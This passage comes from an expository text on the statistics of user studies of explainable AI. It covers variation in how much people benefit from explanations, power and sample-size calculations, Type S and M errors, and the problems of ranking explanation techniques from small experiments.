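People who put more effort into a test may do better, but effort is hard to measure. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, the total time people took correlated with their accuracy at .325. Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, and it accounts for only about 11% of the variance. With 100 people, however, a correlation this large would arise by chance in only about one study in a thousand. The extra time may have improved the answers, or people who are good at such tasks may also be more patient. For individual questions, the researchers found that time differed between right and wrong answers with only one of the four explanations, the description of the next action.

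Participants can also spend time on a page without reading the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation and could then choose again. The researchers put an attention test inside the explanation, and participants failed it, probably because people don't read explanations closely when the task is easy and the AI confirms their first choice. They also spent much less time on the suggestion in those cases. In a simulation test, someone who skips the explanation in effect takes the test without it, so researchers can mistake a difference in effort for a difference in how much people benefit from explanations.

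Memory should matter when people study explained examples first and later predict new ones without the explanations. Borowski and colleagues kept the reference images on the screen, so their participants had little to remember. But memory still affected the study's earlier experiment with ten experts, in which some questions came without reference images. The researchers repeated a few questions of each kind at the end. Accuracy rose most on those without reference images, and many participants said they remembered the repeated questions. They had learned the right answer after each attempt, so they could pick the correct photograph the second time without knowing what the feature map responds to. Researchers who want to measure understanding should therefore test people on new items. The experiment did not test whether people with better memories also predict new items better.

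Participants described a wide range of strategies to Borowski and colleagues. Some looked for colours or edges, others for repeated patterns, orientations or small objects. Most changed their approach during the experiment, and lay participants in particular said feedback helped them find new strategies. A few worked by elimination. If one of the two photographs resembled the reference images that activated the feature map least, they chose the other.

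Participants sometimes need to notice only one thing to answer correctly. The reward forecast in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment showed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. Only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the negative sign could identify it. Accuracy was 50.5% for this goal and close to the 25% expected from guessing for the other three. An explanation with such a shortcut can divide participants into those who see it and those who don't, even if they are similar in general ability. The two clusters in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues may have arisen in a similar way.

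People can also misread an explanation in the same way as each other. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Players who saw certain parts of the screen highlighted tended to infer a goal that the agent did not have. Towers and colleagues suspect that the features people considered important for each goal differed from those the network relied on. When most participants make the same mistake, mean accuracy falls but variation between them need not increase.

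### How people use rating scales

Many studies of explanations ask participants to rate how well they understand a model. People with the same understanding can give different ratings because they use the scale differently. One person may tick "strongly agree" whenever nothing seems unclear, while another reserves it for complete certainty. Predictions don't have this problem because researchers can check whether each one matches the model's output.

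In the study by Borowski and colleagues, accuracy varied little between people, but their opinions of the synthetic images varied a great deal. The average rating was near zero on a scale from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive), which could easily be mistaken for general indifference. In fact, some participants found the images intuitive and others did not.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked 128 people to rate their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" in seven scenarios. People who gave high ratings in one scenario tended to give them in the others too. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that usually falls between 0 and 1, was .81. The consistency could come from differences in people's actual understanding, their confidence or how they use the scale, and the ratings alone are not enough to distinguish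 these explanations.

The researchers also asked participants how helpful they had found the explanations. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful also tended to rate their understanding higher (r = .32), but receiving an explanation had not increased their understanding more than it had for other participants (r = −.01). A company that asks its staff which explanations helped them most might therefore mainly learn which staff tend to give high ratings.

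In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood an explanation also did not correlate with their accuracy. With the description of the next action, accuracy even fell as confidence rose. Researchers therefore cannot use self-rated understanding to identify people who predict a model well or to estimate τ².

### How much the benefit varies

Truss and colleagues give one of the clearest estimates of how much people differ in what they gain from an explanation. They showed participants seven charts of the kind explainable AI produces, for models that predict things like credit risk, heart attacks and demand for rental bikes. Each participant saw every chart once without text and once with a language model's written explanation. Half saw the charts without text first, and half saw the explained charts first.

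Mean perceived understanding rose by 0.35 on a five-point scale, from 3.61 to 3.96. The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model that let the gain vary between people, and estimated its standard deviation at 0.49, which is larger than the average gain. If the gains follow a normal distribution, zero lies about 0.7 standard deviations (0.35/0.49) below the mean, so about 24% of people would feel that the texts did not improve their understanding or made it worse.

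These figures measure perceived understanding. Participants did not have to predict a model's output, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a text that sounds logical may create an illusion of understanding. The true effect of explanations in a simulation test might be smaller, and it might vary either more or less between people.

Average ratings rose for 55.5% of participants, stayed the same for 18.8% and fell for 25.8%. Each average rests on only seven ratings, which fluctuate from one occasion to the next, so a fall doesn't show that the texts confused the participant. Even if everybody had truly gained 0.35 points, this fluctuation would probably have lowered the average of more than a fifth of the participants. The evidence that people benefit differently comes from the statistical model, which allows for the fluctuation, and not from the number of people whose ratings fell.

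People who gave low ratings without the texts gained the most, with a correlation of −.69 between a person's starting level and gain. Such a correlation can narrow the spread of ratings, and their standard deviation did fall from 1.13 to 0.97. People who rarely used explanation tools also gained more than regular users. Perhaps they had more to learn from the texts, but the scale may also have limited regular users' gains, since someone who already rates every chart 5 cannot go higher. By contrast, frequent users of AI in general gained more trust from the texts than infrequent users, so it matters which kind of experience researchers measure.

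A similar pattern can appear in a simulation test by chance. Suppose someone with a true accuracy of 65% is unlucky and scores 50% on 20 items without an explanation. On a second test with an explanation, they will score 65% on average even if the explanation is useless. Researchers who select the people with the lowest first scores and measure their gains will therefore almost always find an improvement. To avoid this, they can group people by their scores on a separate test, or fit a model that separates true accuracy from trial noise.

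The ComplLLM study by Guo and colleagues resembles the second case in the invented example, in which people start out equal but benefit unequally. In the study, 232 people each read 28 conversations with a chatbot and judged whether the last response in each was toxic. They always saw the verdict of an earlier group of annotators. Seven of the conversations came with no further help, seven came with brief hints from the trained language model about what the annotators might have missed, and the remaining 14 came with other kinds of help.

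Participants were right 49.8% of the time without further help and 60.9% with the hints. They differed little in accuracy without further help (a standard deviation of 0.10 in log-odds) but more in how much they benefited from the hints (a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.46). Without further help, a participant one standard deviation below the average in skill would be right about 47% of the time, and a participant one standard deviation above it about 52%. With the hints, a participant of average skill would be right 61% of the time if their benefit was average, 71% if it was one standard deviation higher, and about 50% if it was one standard deviation lower. If the benefits follow a normal distribution, about one person in six gained nothing or did worse.

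The contrast between skill and benefit arises partly because people without help performed at chance. Baseline differences would probably be larger in a task that some people can do unaided. The estimate of how much benefit varied is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.67. The study could not identify who benefited, because with only seven conversations in each condition, trial noise gives an individual's gain a standard deviation of about 26 points, far more than the true differences. Participants also judged conversations rather than predicting a model's behavior, so the study, like the one by Truss and colleagues, did not measure simulation accuracy.

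Researchers could look for the same variation in simulation tests. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people estimated the price that an AI would predict for a house, after training with one of three types of explanation or with none. They also rated their own theoretical and practical knowledge of AI from 0 to 10. The researchers call for work on how the effectiveness of the explanations varies between individuals.

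### When an average effect misleads

The average gain is enough for some decisions. For example, if a bank will show the same explanation to every loan officer, the total number of correct predictions depends only on the average gain, even if some officers benefit more than others. The average is a poor guide when the bank can choose which officers see the explanation, or when its officers differ from the people in the study.

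Suppose an explanation raises the accuracy of trainees by 12 points and lowers that of experienced officers, who find it distracting, by 6. In a study where two thirds of the participants are trainees, the average effect is a gain of 6 points. That average is correct for the study, but it would not hold in a bank where two thirds of the officers are experienced. There, giving everyone the explanation would leave average accuracy unchanged, while giving it only to trainees would raise it by 4 points.

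In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines what workers need from AI at work, participants' accounts suggest that a detailed explanation can slow down an expert, while a brief one can leave a trainee without enough guidance. Because these accounts report what people want, they do not show that the same explanation would raise one group's accuracy and lower the other's, but they are a reason to test for that effect.

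An average can also hide differences between situations. Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw only a text explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Text explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the AI, which helped in some cases and hurt in others.

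An average effect near zero is especially hard to interpret, because it can mean that almost nobody was affected or that some people were helped and others harmed. Guo and colleagues also gave participants an AI verdict, "toxic" or "not toxic", without an explanation. On average it made no clear difference, with an effect of −0.07 in log-odds. The estimated standard deviation of this effect between people was 0.28, which would mean that the verdict helped a sizeable minority and harmed the rest. But the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.03 to 0.51, so the verdict may also have had almost the same effect on everyone.

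Subgroup claims need even larger samples than claims about averages, which is the usual objection to them. Suppose a study divides its participants into two equal groups, such as lay people and experts, and estimates the explanation effect in each. Each estimate uses half of the people, so its standard error is √2 times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The difference between the two effects therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect, and estimating it equally well takes four times as many people. If 500 people are enough to detect an average effect of a certain size, detecting a difference of the same size between the groups takes 2,000, and detecting a difference half as large takes 8,000.

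Small subgroups can also produce patterns that disappear in the next study. Borowski and colleagues divided their experts into three levels, from people who knew the type of network to people who had used the explanation technique. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with expertise in the first experiment and rose with it in the second. Some subgroups contained only one person, and the researchers drew no conclusion from them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the high-expertise groups had 36 to 52 people for each version of the AI's style and context. The researchers found no reliable sign that expertise changed the effect of style or context, but groups of this size would reveal only large differences.

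Testing more subgroups raises the risk of a false positive. If an explanation helps everyone equally and researchers run ten independent subgroup tests at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Truss and colleagues corrected for this. Frequent AI users seemed to gain more perceived understanding than others (p = .020), but the difference was not significant after the correction. The larger gains of people who rarely used explanation tools remained clearly significant.

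The objection is weaker against the claim that benefit varies at all. Truss and colleagues and Guo and colleagues estimated the spread of benefits across all their participants without specifying in advance who would gain. Such an estimate requires several answers from each person with and without the explanation, and a large spread (ω²) limits how precisely even a within-subject design can measure the average effect. If researchers want to identify the people who benefit, they should choose the groups before collecting data and recruit enough people for each. Borowski and colleagues chose their groups in advance, recruiting experts and lay people for the same task, but detecting a gap of a few points between the groups would require many more than 23 participants.

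## How differences between people reduce statistical power

When researchers randomly divide people into two groups, one group will almost always be somewhat better at predicting the AI's outputs, even before anyone sees an explanation. This chance gap tends to be larger when people differ more in skill. A between-subjects study can detect the effect of explanations only if that effect is large compared with such gaps, so a wider spread in scores means the study needs more participants.

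### From the spread to the number of people

Suppose each group has n people, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of s. The variance of each group's mean is then s²/n. Because the groups contain different people, the chance errors in the two means are independent, and the variance of the difference between the means is the sum, 2s²/n. The standard error of the difference is the square root of this:

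standard error = s × √(2/n)

A difference is statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would find a larger difference and half a smaller one, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true effect, δ, must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving δ = 2.80 × s × √(2/n) for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

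n = 2 × 2.80² × s²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × s²/δ²

| Standard deviation of scores | 10-point effect | 5-point effect | 2-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 per group | 63 per group | 392 per group |
| 20 points | 63 per group | 251 per group | 1,570 per group |

Very small groups need one or two more people than the table shows, because the researchers must also estimate the standard deviation from the data. Doubling the standard deviation or halving the effect quadruples the required number. Hong and Roth observed a gain of 2 points. If the standard deviation were 20 points, researchers would have to test more than 3,000 people to detect an effect of that size between two separate groups.

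If the number of participants is fixed, the same relation gives a minimum detectable effect of about 3.96 × s/√n. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, this effect is about 11 points.

In the invented loan test, most of the required sample size is due to differences in skill. Scores on the 20 items had a standard deviation of 20 points, and about three quarters of the variance reflected true differences between people. If everyone had been equally skilled, only trial noise would have remained, and 71 people per group would have been enough to detect a 5-point effect. With the differences in skill, the test needs 251 per group. Unlimited items would remove the trial noise, but the test would still need about 190 per group.

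When an explanation helps people unequally, the two groups usually have different standard deviations, and s² in the formula becomes the average of their variances. In the earlier example, an explanation raises one person in ten from guessing to 92% accuracy, so the average gain is 4.2 percentage points. Detecting that gain on a 20-item test takes about 178 people per group. If everyone had gained 4.2 points, 111 per group would be enough.

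### Effects measured in standard deviations

Researchers often plan studies with a standardised effect size instead of a gain in points. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Using d shortens the formula for the number of people per group to about 15.7/d².

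The value of d depends on who takes part as well as on what the explanation does. Suppose an explanation adds 5 points to everybody's accuracy. Among engineering students whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, d is 0.5, a medium effect. In a mixed sample with a standard deviation of 20 points, d is 0.25. The smaller d correctly reflects that the effect is harder to detect in the mixed sample, but it does not mean that the explanation worked less well there.

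In the heatmap experiment, for example, accuracy fell by 8.1 points between the 85% and 70% heatmaps, about a quarter more than the 6.6-point fall between the 100% and 85% heatmaps. Baer and colleagues report standardised effect sizes (d) of 0.51 for the first fall and 0.31 for the second, which makes the first look about two thirds larger. Most of that gap arises because people with fully correct heatmaps varied so much in accuracy.

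A plan based on a "medium" effect therefore doesn't specify how many points of gain the study can detect. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tests a conversational tool for correcting people's misreadings of AI explanations, is a typical case. The researchers compared three conditions for each of two kinds of explanation and planned for an f of 0.25, the conventional medium value, which required 53 people per condition, or 318 in all. For several groups, f is the standard deviation of the group means divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. If a simulation test used the same plan and its three means were evenly spaced, the best condition would have to beat the worst by about 12 points if scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, but by only about 6 if they had a standard deviation of 10. Researchers who first decide how many points would matter, and then estimate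 the spread of scores, can tell whether their planned study is large enough to detect a difference of that size.

### Re-planning the heatmap experiment

Baer and colleagues calculated power in points. With their assumed standard deviation of 17.3 points and 50 people per group, the standard error of a difference is 3.5 points. They used one-tailed tests, which look only for a loss of accuracy. This lowers the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645, so 80% power requires a true effect of 2.49 standard errors. Their minimum detectable effect is therefore 8.6 points.

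The observed standard deviations were 23.7 points with fully correct heatmaps and 17.9 with the 85% heatmaps, with 51 people in each group. This spread raises the standard error to 4.2 points and the minimum detectable effect to about 10.3. The researchers considered a loss of 10 points important. Under their assumptions, they had an 89% chance of detecting a loss of that size, but with the observed spread the chance was about 78%.

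The observed difference, 6.6 points, was well below what the study could reliably detect. If that is the true difference, the experiment had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. About 126 people per group would have given 80% power with a one-sided test, or 159 with a two-sided test. Longer tests would not have solved the problem. Even without any trial noise, the standard deviations would have been 21.9 and 14.6 points, and the study would have needed about 99 people per group, nearly twice as many as it had.

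These numbers assume that the true difference equals the observed one, which is uncertain. If the true loss were 5 points, a one-tailed test would need 218 people per group. The calculation's more reliable lesson is about the assumed spread. The researchers could have worked out the largest possible standard deviation instead of assuming evenly spread scores. If nobody's true accuracy is below 50%, scores on a 20-item test can have a standard deviation of at most about 26 points, which happens when some people guess and the others are always right. Planning to detect a difference of 8.6 points even in that case would have required about 115 people per group.

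### Significant results that are too large or have the wrong sign

Low power makes a study likely to miss a real effect, and it distorts the effects that the study does find. A small study of a small effect can reach significance only if chance has inflated the estimate or pushed it far in the wrong direction.

Gelman and Tuerlinckx named Type S and Type M errors in 2000, and *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) showed how to estimate them for a particular study. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, such as a significant loss of accuracy when the explanation actually helps. A Type M error is a significant result of the wrong magnitude. Gelman and Carlin measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

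Suppose an explanation truly raises accuracy by 3 points, and researchers test it with 32 people per group whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between groups is 5 points, so an estimate must reach 9.8 points in either direction to be significant. A gain of 9.8 points is 1.36 standard errors above the true effect, and chance produces a gain at least that large in 8.7% of studies. A loss of 9.8 points is 2.56 standard errors below the true effect, and a loss at least that large occurs in about 0.5% of studies.

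The power is the sum of these two probabilities, about 9%. About 6% of the significant results (0.5 out of 9.2) have the wrong sign. Every significant estimate is at least three times the size of the true effect, and the average one is about 12 points, four times the true effect. If 100 teams ran this study and journals published only the significant results, they would publish about nine papers, nearly all reporting a gain of 10 points or more.

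The next table repeats the calculation for larger groups, with the same true effect and the same spread.

| People per group | Standard error (points) | Power | Smallest significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.0 | 9% | 9.8 | 4.0 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 19% | 5.5 | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| 350 | 1.5 | 51% | 3.0 | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
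| 700 | 1.1 | 80% | 2.1 | 1.1 | practically none |

Gelman and Carlin observe that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, while estimates with the wrong sign become common only below about 10%. In a study with 100 people per group, a helpful explanation would therefore rarely appear harmful, but if its true effect were 3 points, any significant estimate would overstate that effect by more than half.

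Gelman and Carlin name between-subjects designs as a source of high variation. One of their examples is a 2013 study by Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius, which reported that voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. The study compared different women instead of following the same ones, and its p-value of .035 implied a standard error of 8.1 points. Political preferences usually change little during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered a difference of 2 points to be at the upper end of what was plausible. If the true effect is 2 points, such a study has 6% power, and its significant results have the wrong sign 24% of the time and exaggerate the effect almost tenfold on average.

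An exaggerated result can also lead the next study to recruit too few people. In the invented case, a team that read about a gain of 12 points and planned for 80% power to detect it would recruit 44 people per group. To detect the true gain of 3 points with the same power, it would need about 700. With 44, its power is 11%, and if it does get a significant result, the estimate will again look large enough to justify a small sample. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the study, such as from a literature review, and trying a range of plausible values. They warn that even then, published estimates tend to be too high, because significant results are more likely to be published.

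*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two error measures help little in designing a study or interpreting its results. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero, and reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would count as significant. In the invented case, the critical effect size is 9.8 points, which researchers can calculate without guessing the true effect. A study of this size could therefore never have reported a significant gain of 3 points. Testing against a minimum effect answers a more useful question but requires more participants. With a true gain of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20, researchers need about 700 people per group to show that the gain exceeds 2 points, compared with 251 to show that it exceeds zero.

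Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, also has reservations. He recommends these calculations to others but typically doesn't use them himself, because he is reluctant to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Both sides accept that selecting significant results from small studies inflates effects, but they disagree about how to report the problem. For someone planning a simulation test, the minimum detectable effect and the critical effect size are probably enough. The exaggeration ratio is more helpful to a reader who sees a surprisingly large gain in a study with 30 people per group.

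*Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) points out that a non-significant result may simply reflect a small sample or high variability. It recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. High variability weakens these tests too. With a standard deviation of 20 points and an explanation that has no effect, researchers need about 274 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out both a gain and a loss of 5 points. That is slightly more people than they need to detect a 5-point gain.

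### How many people researchers test

Studies of explanations in healthcare rarely have this many participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies, which had an average of 34.5 participants. About half of the quantitative studies (21) had 16 participants or fewer, and only 6 of those 21 acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. With two groups of eight people and a standard deviation of 20 points, a study could reliably detect only effects of about 30 points or more, nearly twice the 16.5-point difference between the best and worst heatmaps.

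The comparison is somewhat unfair to the healthcare studies. Most of their participants had medical training, which makes them hard to recruit, and many studies measured trust or satisfaction instead of prediction. Some also tested each person in several conditions, which can require far fewer people. But a quantitative study with 16 participants provides little evidence about modest differences between separate groups, whatever it measures.

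Explainable AI researchers rarely justify their sample sizes. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman checked 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. They accepted any reason that the researchers had considered before collecting data, including a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies, but 88% of the papers gave none. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Peters and Carman think it unlikely that researchers did a power analysis without mentioning it, since reporting one would have strengthened their papers. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples, although the correlation was weak (.18). About two thirds of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 85% of those had not justified their sample size.

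Some papers do not report how many people took part, so readers cannot calculate a standard error. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128 that tested an explanation technique with people. Of these, 13 did not report the number of participants, 3 gave only an approximate figure, and some others relied on two or three experts. The share in the title is probably too low, because the search depended on particular phrases in titles and abstracts. Peters and Carman had found 220 user studies by mid-2022, though with broader criteria. The missing participant numbers do not depend on the search terms in the same way.

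Small samples are still common in 2026, though some researchers now report what effect sizes they could have detected. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a game alongside an AI agent. The researchers aimed for 30 participants, because similar studies had used about that many and recruitment was difficult, and ended up with 38. Copying earlier sample sizes is common, but it repeats any problems with those studies. The researchers later calculated that their main comparison had 80% power only for a d of 0.86 or more, which would be 17 points in a simulation test with a standard deviation of 20. The observed d was 0.59. They described the study as underpowered for medium effects and presented it as exploratory.

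Larger online experiments can also lose statistical power when their groups are uneven. For its forward simulation study, *CoAX* (2026) recruited 335 people and assigned them to no explanation or one of two types of explanation in a ratio of 1 to 4 to 2. The group without explanations would have had about 48 people, and the largest group about 191. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison between those two groups could detect a difference of about 9 points, whereas splitting the same people equally between them could reduce this to about 7. Adding people to the larger group can't fully make up for the small size of the other. The study also tested people both with and without explanations, and these comparisons within a person don't depend on group sizes in the same way.

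Another 165 people, about a third of those screened, failed a comprehension check and were excluded. People who misunderstand the task tend to score near chance, so excluding them probably narrows the spread of scores and raises power. However, the result then applies only to people who would pass the check.

Exclusions do more harm when they fall mainly on one group. The plan for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), based on simulated data, required 85 people in each of four conditions to detect a small effect. The researchers had to recruit 551 people because 196 failed an attention check, 130 of them in the condition without AI support. They suspect that these 130 overlooked the instructions hidden in the text because, unlike the other participants, they were not used to finding text on the screen. Whatever the reason, a group that has lost its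 less attentive members is no longer a random sample of the people assigned to it, and its mean may be higher because of the exclusions alone.

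## Comparing explanation techniques with one another

Researchers often rank explanation techniques to help developers choose one. Ranking techniques requires much more data than testing one against no explanation. Suppose that, in the loan test, explanation A raises accuracy by 6 points and explanation B by 4, and that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers would need 175 people per group for 80% power to detect A's benefit over no explanation, and about 1,570 per group for the same power to detect A's 2-point lead over B. With 50 per group, A would score higher than B in only 69% of studies.

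Comparing effects from different experiments is even harder. If techniques A and B share a control group, that group's chance error cancels out when we subtract one effect from the other. If each has its own control group, both groups' errors remain and the variance of the difference doubles, so the comparison needs twice as many people per group to be equally precise.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five techniques to 45 with ten. If researchers test five equally good techniques on 50 people each, the highest mean will exceed the lowest by 6.6 points on average, by chance alone. If they compare all ten pairs at the 5% level, they have about a 29% chance of at least one false positive. With ten techniques, the chance is about 60%.

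Several corrections keep this risk at 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with ten pairs, each p-value must be below 0.5%. Holm's method applies this threshold only to the smallest p-value, uses a slightly looser one for each p-value after it, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Tukey's test, designed for comparing all pairs of means, bases its threshold on the gap that chance would produce between the highest and lowest mean. Corrections reduce power, so detecting a given difference takes more people. With Bonferroni, it takes about 70% more with five techniques and more than twice as many with ten.

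Chance differences between groups can also distort a ranking. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested decisions rather than simulation. The group assigned to rule-based explanations averaged 2.27 of 4 correct decisions before seeing the explanations and 2.23 afterwards, while the group assigned to counterfactual explanations went from 1.70 to 1.85. Comparing only the later scores would make rule-based explanations look much better, even though the group that saw them got slightly worse and the other group improved slightly.

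### Five techniques and 39 tests

Hase and Bansal compared five techniques in 2020. LIME gives a weight to each important word or attribute, and Anchor gives a rule under which the model's output almost always stays the same. Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the output changes. Prototype shows a similar example from the model's training data, and Composite combines the other four. One model classified text excerpts from film reviews, and another used tabular personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

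The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten took a second test with a different technique and the other kind of data. After exclusions, there were 39 tests and 2,166 responses across ten conditions. Each condition had at least three full tests, and the researchers assigned the remaining students to Composite. Students made predictions for the same items before and after they saw explanations. Their average accuracy before the explanations was 62.7% on text and 70.7% on tabular data. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

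| Technique | Change on text | Change on tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only LIME on tabular data produced a significant improvement (p = .014), and this result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten results in the table, which requires p < .005. The estimate of 11 points is also probably too high, since significant effects in small studies tend to be overestimates.

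LIME led Decision Boundary by 6.0 points on tabular data. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for that lead is √(8.83² + 10.08²), or 13.4 points, so LIME could be anywhere from 7 points behind to 19 points ahead. The interval may be somewhat narrower, because both groups predicted the same items and some of the error from the choice of items would cancel out. To detect a true lead of 6 points with 80% power, the researchers would have needed about ten times as many tests.

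The differences between the other pairs are also unclear. The largest gap on tabular data was LIME's lead over Composite, at 10.9 ± 13.6 points. The largest on text was Composite's lead over Decision Boundary, at 5.7 ± 17.3 points. So the experiment does not establish that any of the five techniques is better than any other on either kind of data.

Hase and Bansal cautioned that their intervals were wide and that other techniques might improve accuracy by amounts they had not estimated precisely. They attributed the width partly to giving every student the same items, which removed differences in difficulty between conditions but meant that each additional test added less information.

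The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The standard deviation of the ratings ranged from 1.38 to 2.08 across the ten conditions, which is large for a seven-point scale. LIME on text had a mean rating of 4.78 from 144 ratings, with a margin of error of 1.47. The margin would have been only 0.29 if the ratings had been independent. But they came from a few students who probably used the scale differently, so even many more ratings from the same students would have added little precision.

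### One significant result and one non-significant result

When Hase and Bansal combined the two kinds of data, Prototype raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.53 ± 8.55 points (p = .032) and Composite raised it by 7.36 ± 9.38 (p = .122). Only Prototype's improvement is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that Prototype is better than Composite, because each p-value comes from comparing one technique with no improvement. The difference between the two techniques is 2.2 ± 12.7 points (p ≈ .74) if the estimates are independent.

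This mistake is easy to make because experiments on equally good techniques often differ in whether they find a significant effect. Suppose two techniques have the same true effect, and researchers test each in a separate experiment with 50% power. Half the time, exactly one of the two results will be significant. Even with 80% power, this happens 32% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between datasets. LIME helped significantly on tabular data and not on text, but the difference between the two effects, 10.3 ± 13.0 points, is not itself significant. Hase and Bansal concluded only that a technique that succeeds in one domain might not work equally well in another, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

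### Scores that share a baseline

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six techniques that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classification. For each of three datasets, they tested about 30 people per condition. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with new images. The researchers summarised each technique with a utility score, which is approximately:

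utility = mean accuracy with the explanation / mean accuracy without it

A score of 1.20 means 20% more correct predictions than the baseline group made, which saw no explanations. All six scores depend on that one group, so if its members happen to be unusually bad at predicting the model, every technique looks better than it is.

In one dataset, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph, such as snow. The baseline group's mean accuracy was 61.6%. The published test statistics imply that participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the baseline mean has a standard error of about 2.6 points. In about one study in four, the baseline mean would differ from its true value by 3 points or more. The next table shows how the scores would change if the baseline mean were 3 points higher or lower. The scores are calculated from mean accuracies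 and, at the observed baseline, match the published ones to within 0.01.

| Technique | Mean accuracy (%) | Utility, baseline 61.6% | Utility, baseline 64.6% | Utility, baseline 58.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
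| Saliency | 65.6 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The baseline affects which techniques seem to work but not their order, because every score is divided by the same baseline. With Tukey's test, a technique had to beat the baseline by about 11 points to be significant, and Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad did. If the baseline had been 3 points higher, only Grad-CAM would have been significant. If it had been 3 points lower, Integrated Gradients would have been significant along with the other three.

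Colin and colleagues tested each person in only one condition, partly so that other teams could later add techniques and compare them with the original six. If a team recruits a new baseline group, that group's chance error is added to the comparison. If the team reuses the original baseline, the comparison keeps that baseline's chance error, and the new participants may also differ from the original ones.

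The 11-point threshold also applies to comparisons between techniques. Grad-CAM's 17-point lead over Saliency exceeded it, but Grad-CAM's lead over Occlusion and Occlusion's lead over Saliency did not. A ranking of the six techniques would not show which differences were large enough. In a second dataset, in which a model classified leaves, the threshold was about 8 points and all six techniques scored between 79.6% and 85.0%, so the experiment did not separate any two of them.

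Colin and colleagues nevertheless named SmoothGrad the most useful technique. It was the only one that significantly beat the baseline on both of these datasets, but this again compares the results of significance tests instead of the techniques themselves. Grad-CAM was 8.5 points ahead of SmoothGrad on huskies and wolves and 2.4 points behind on leaves, so its average over the two datasets was higher.

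### Similar averages for different images

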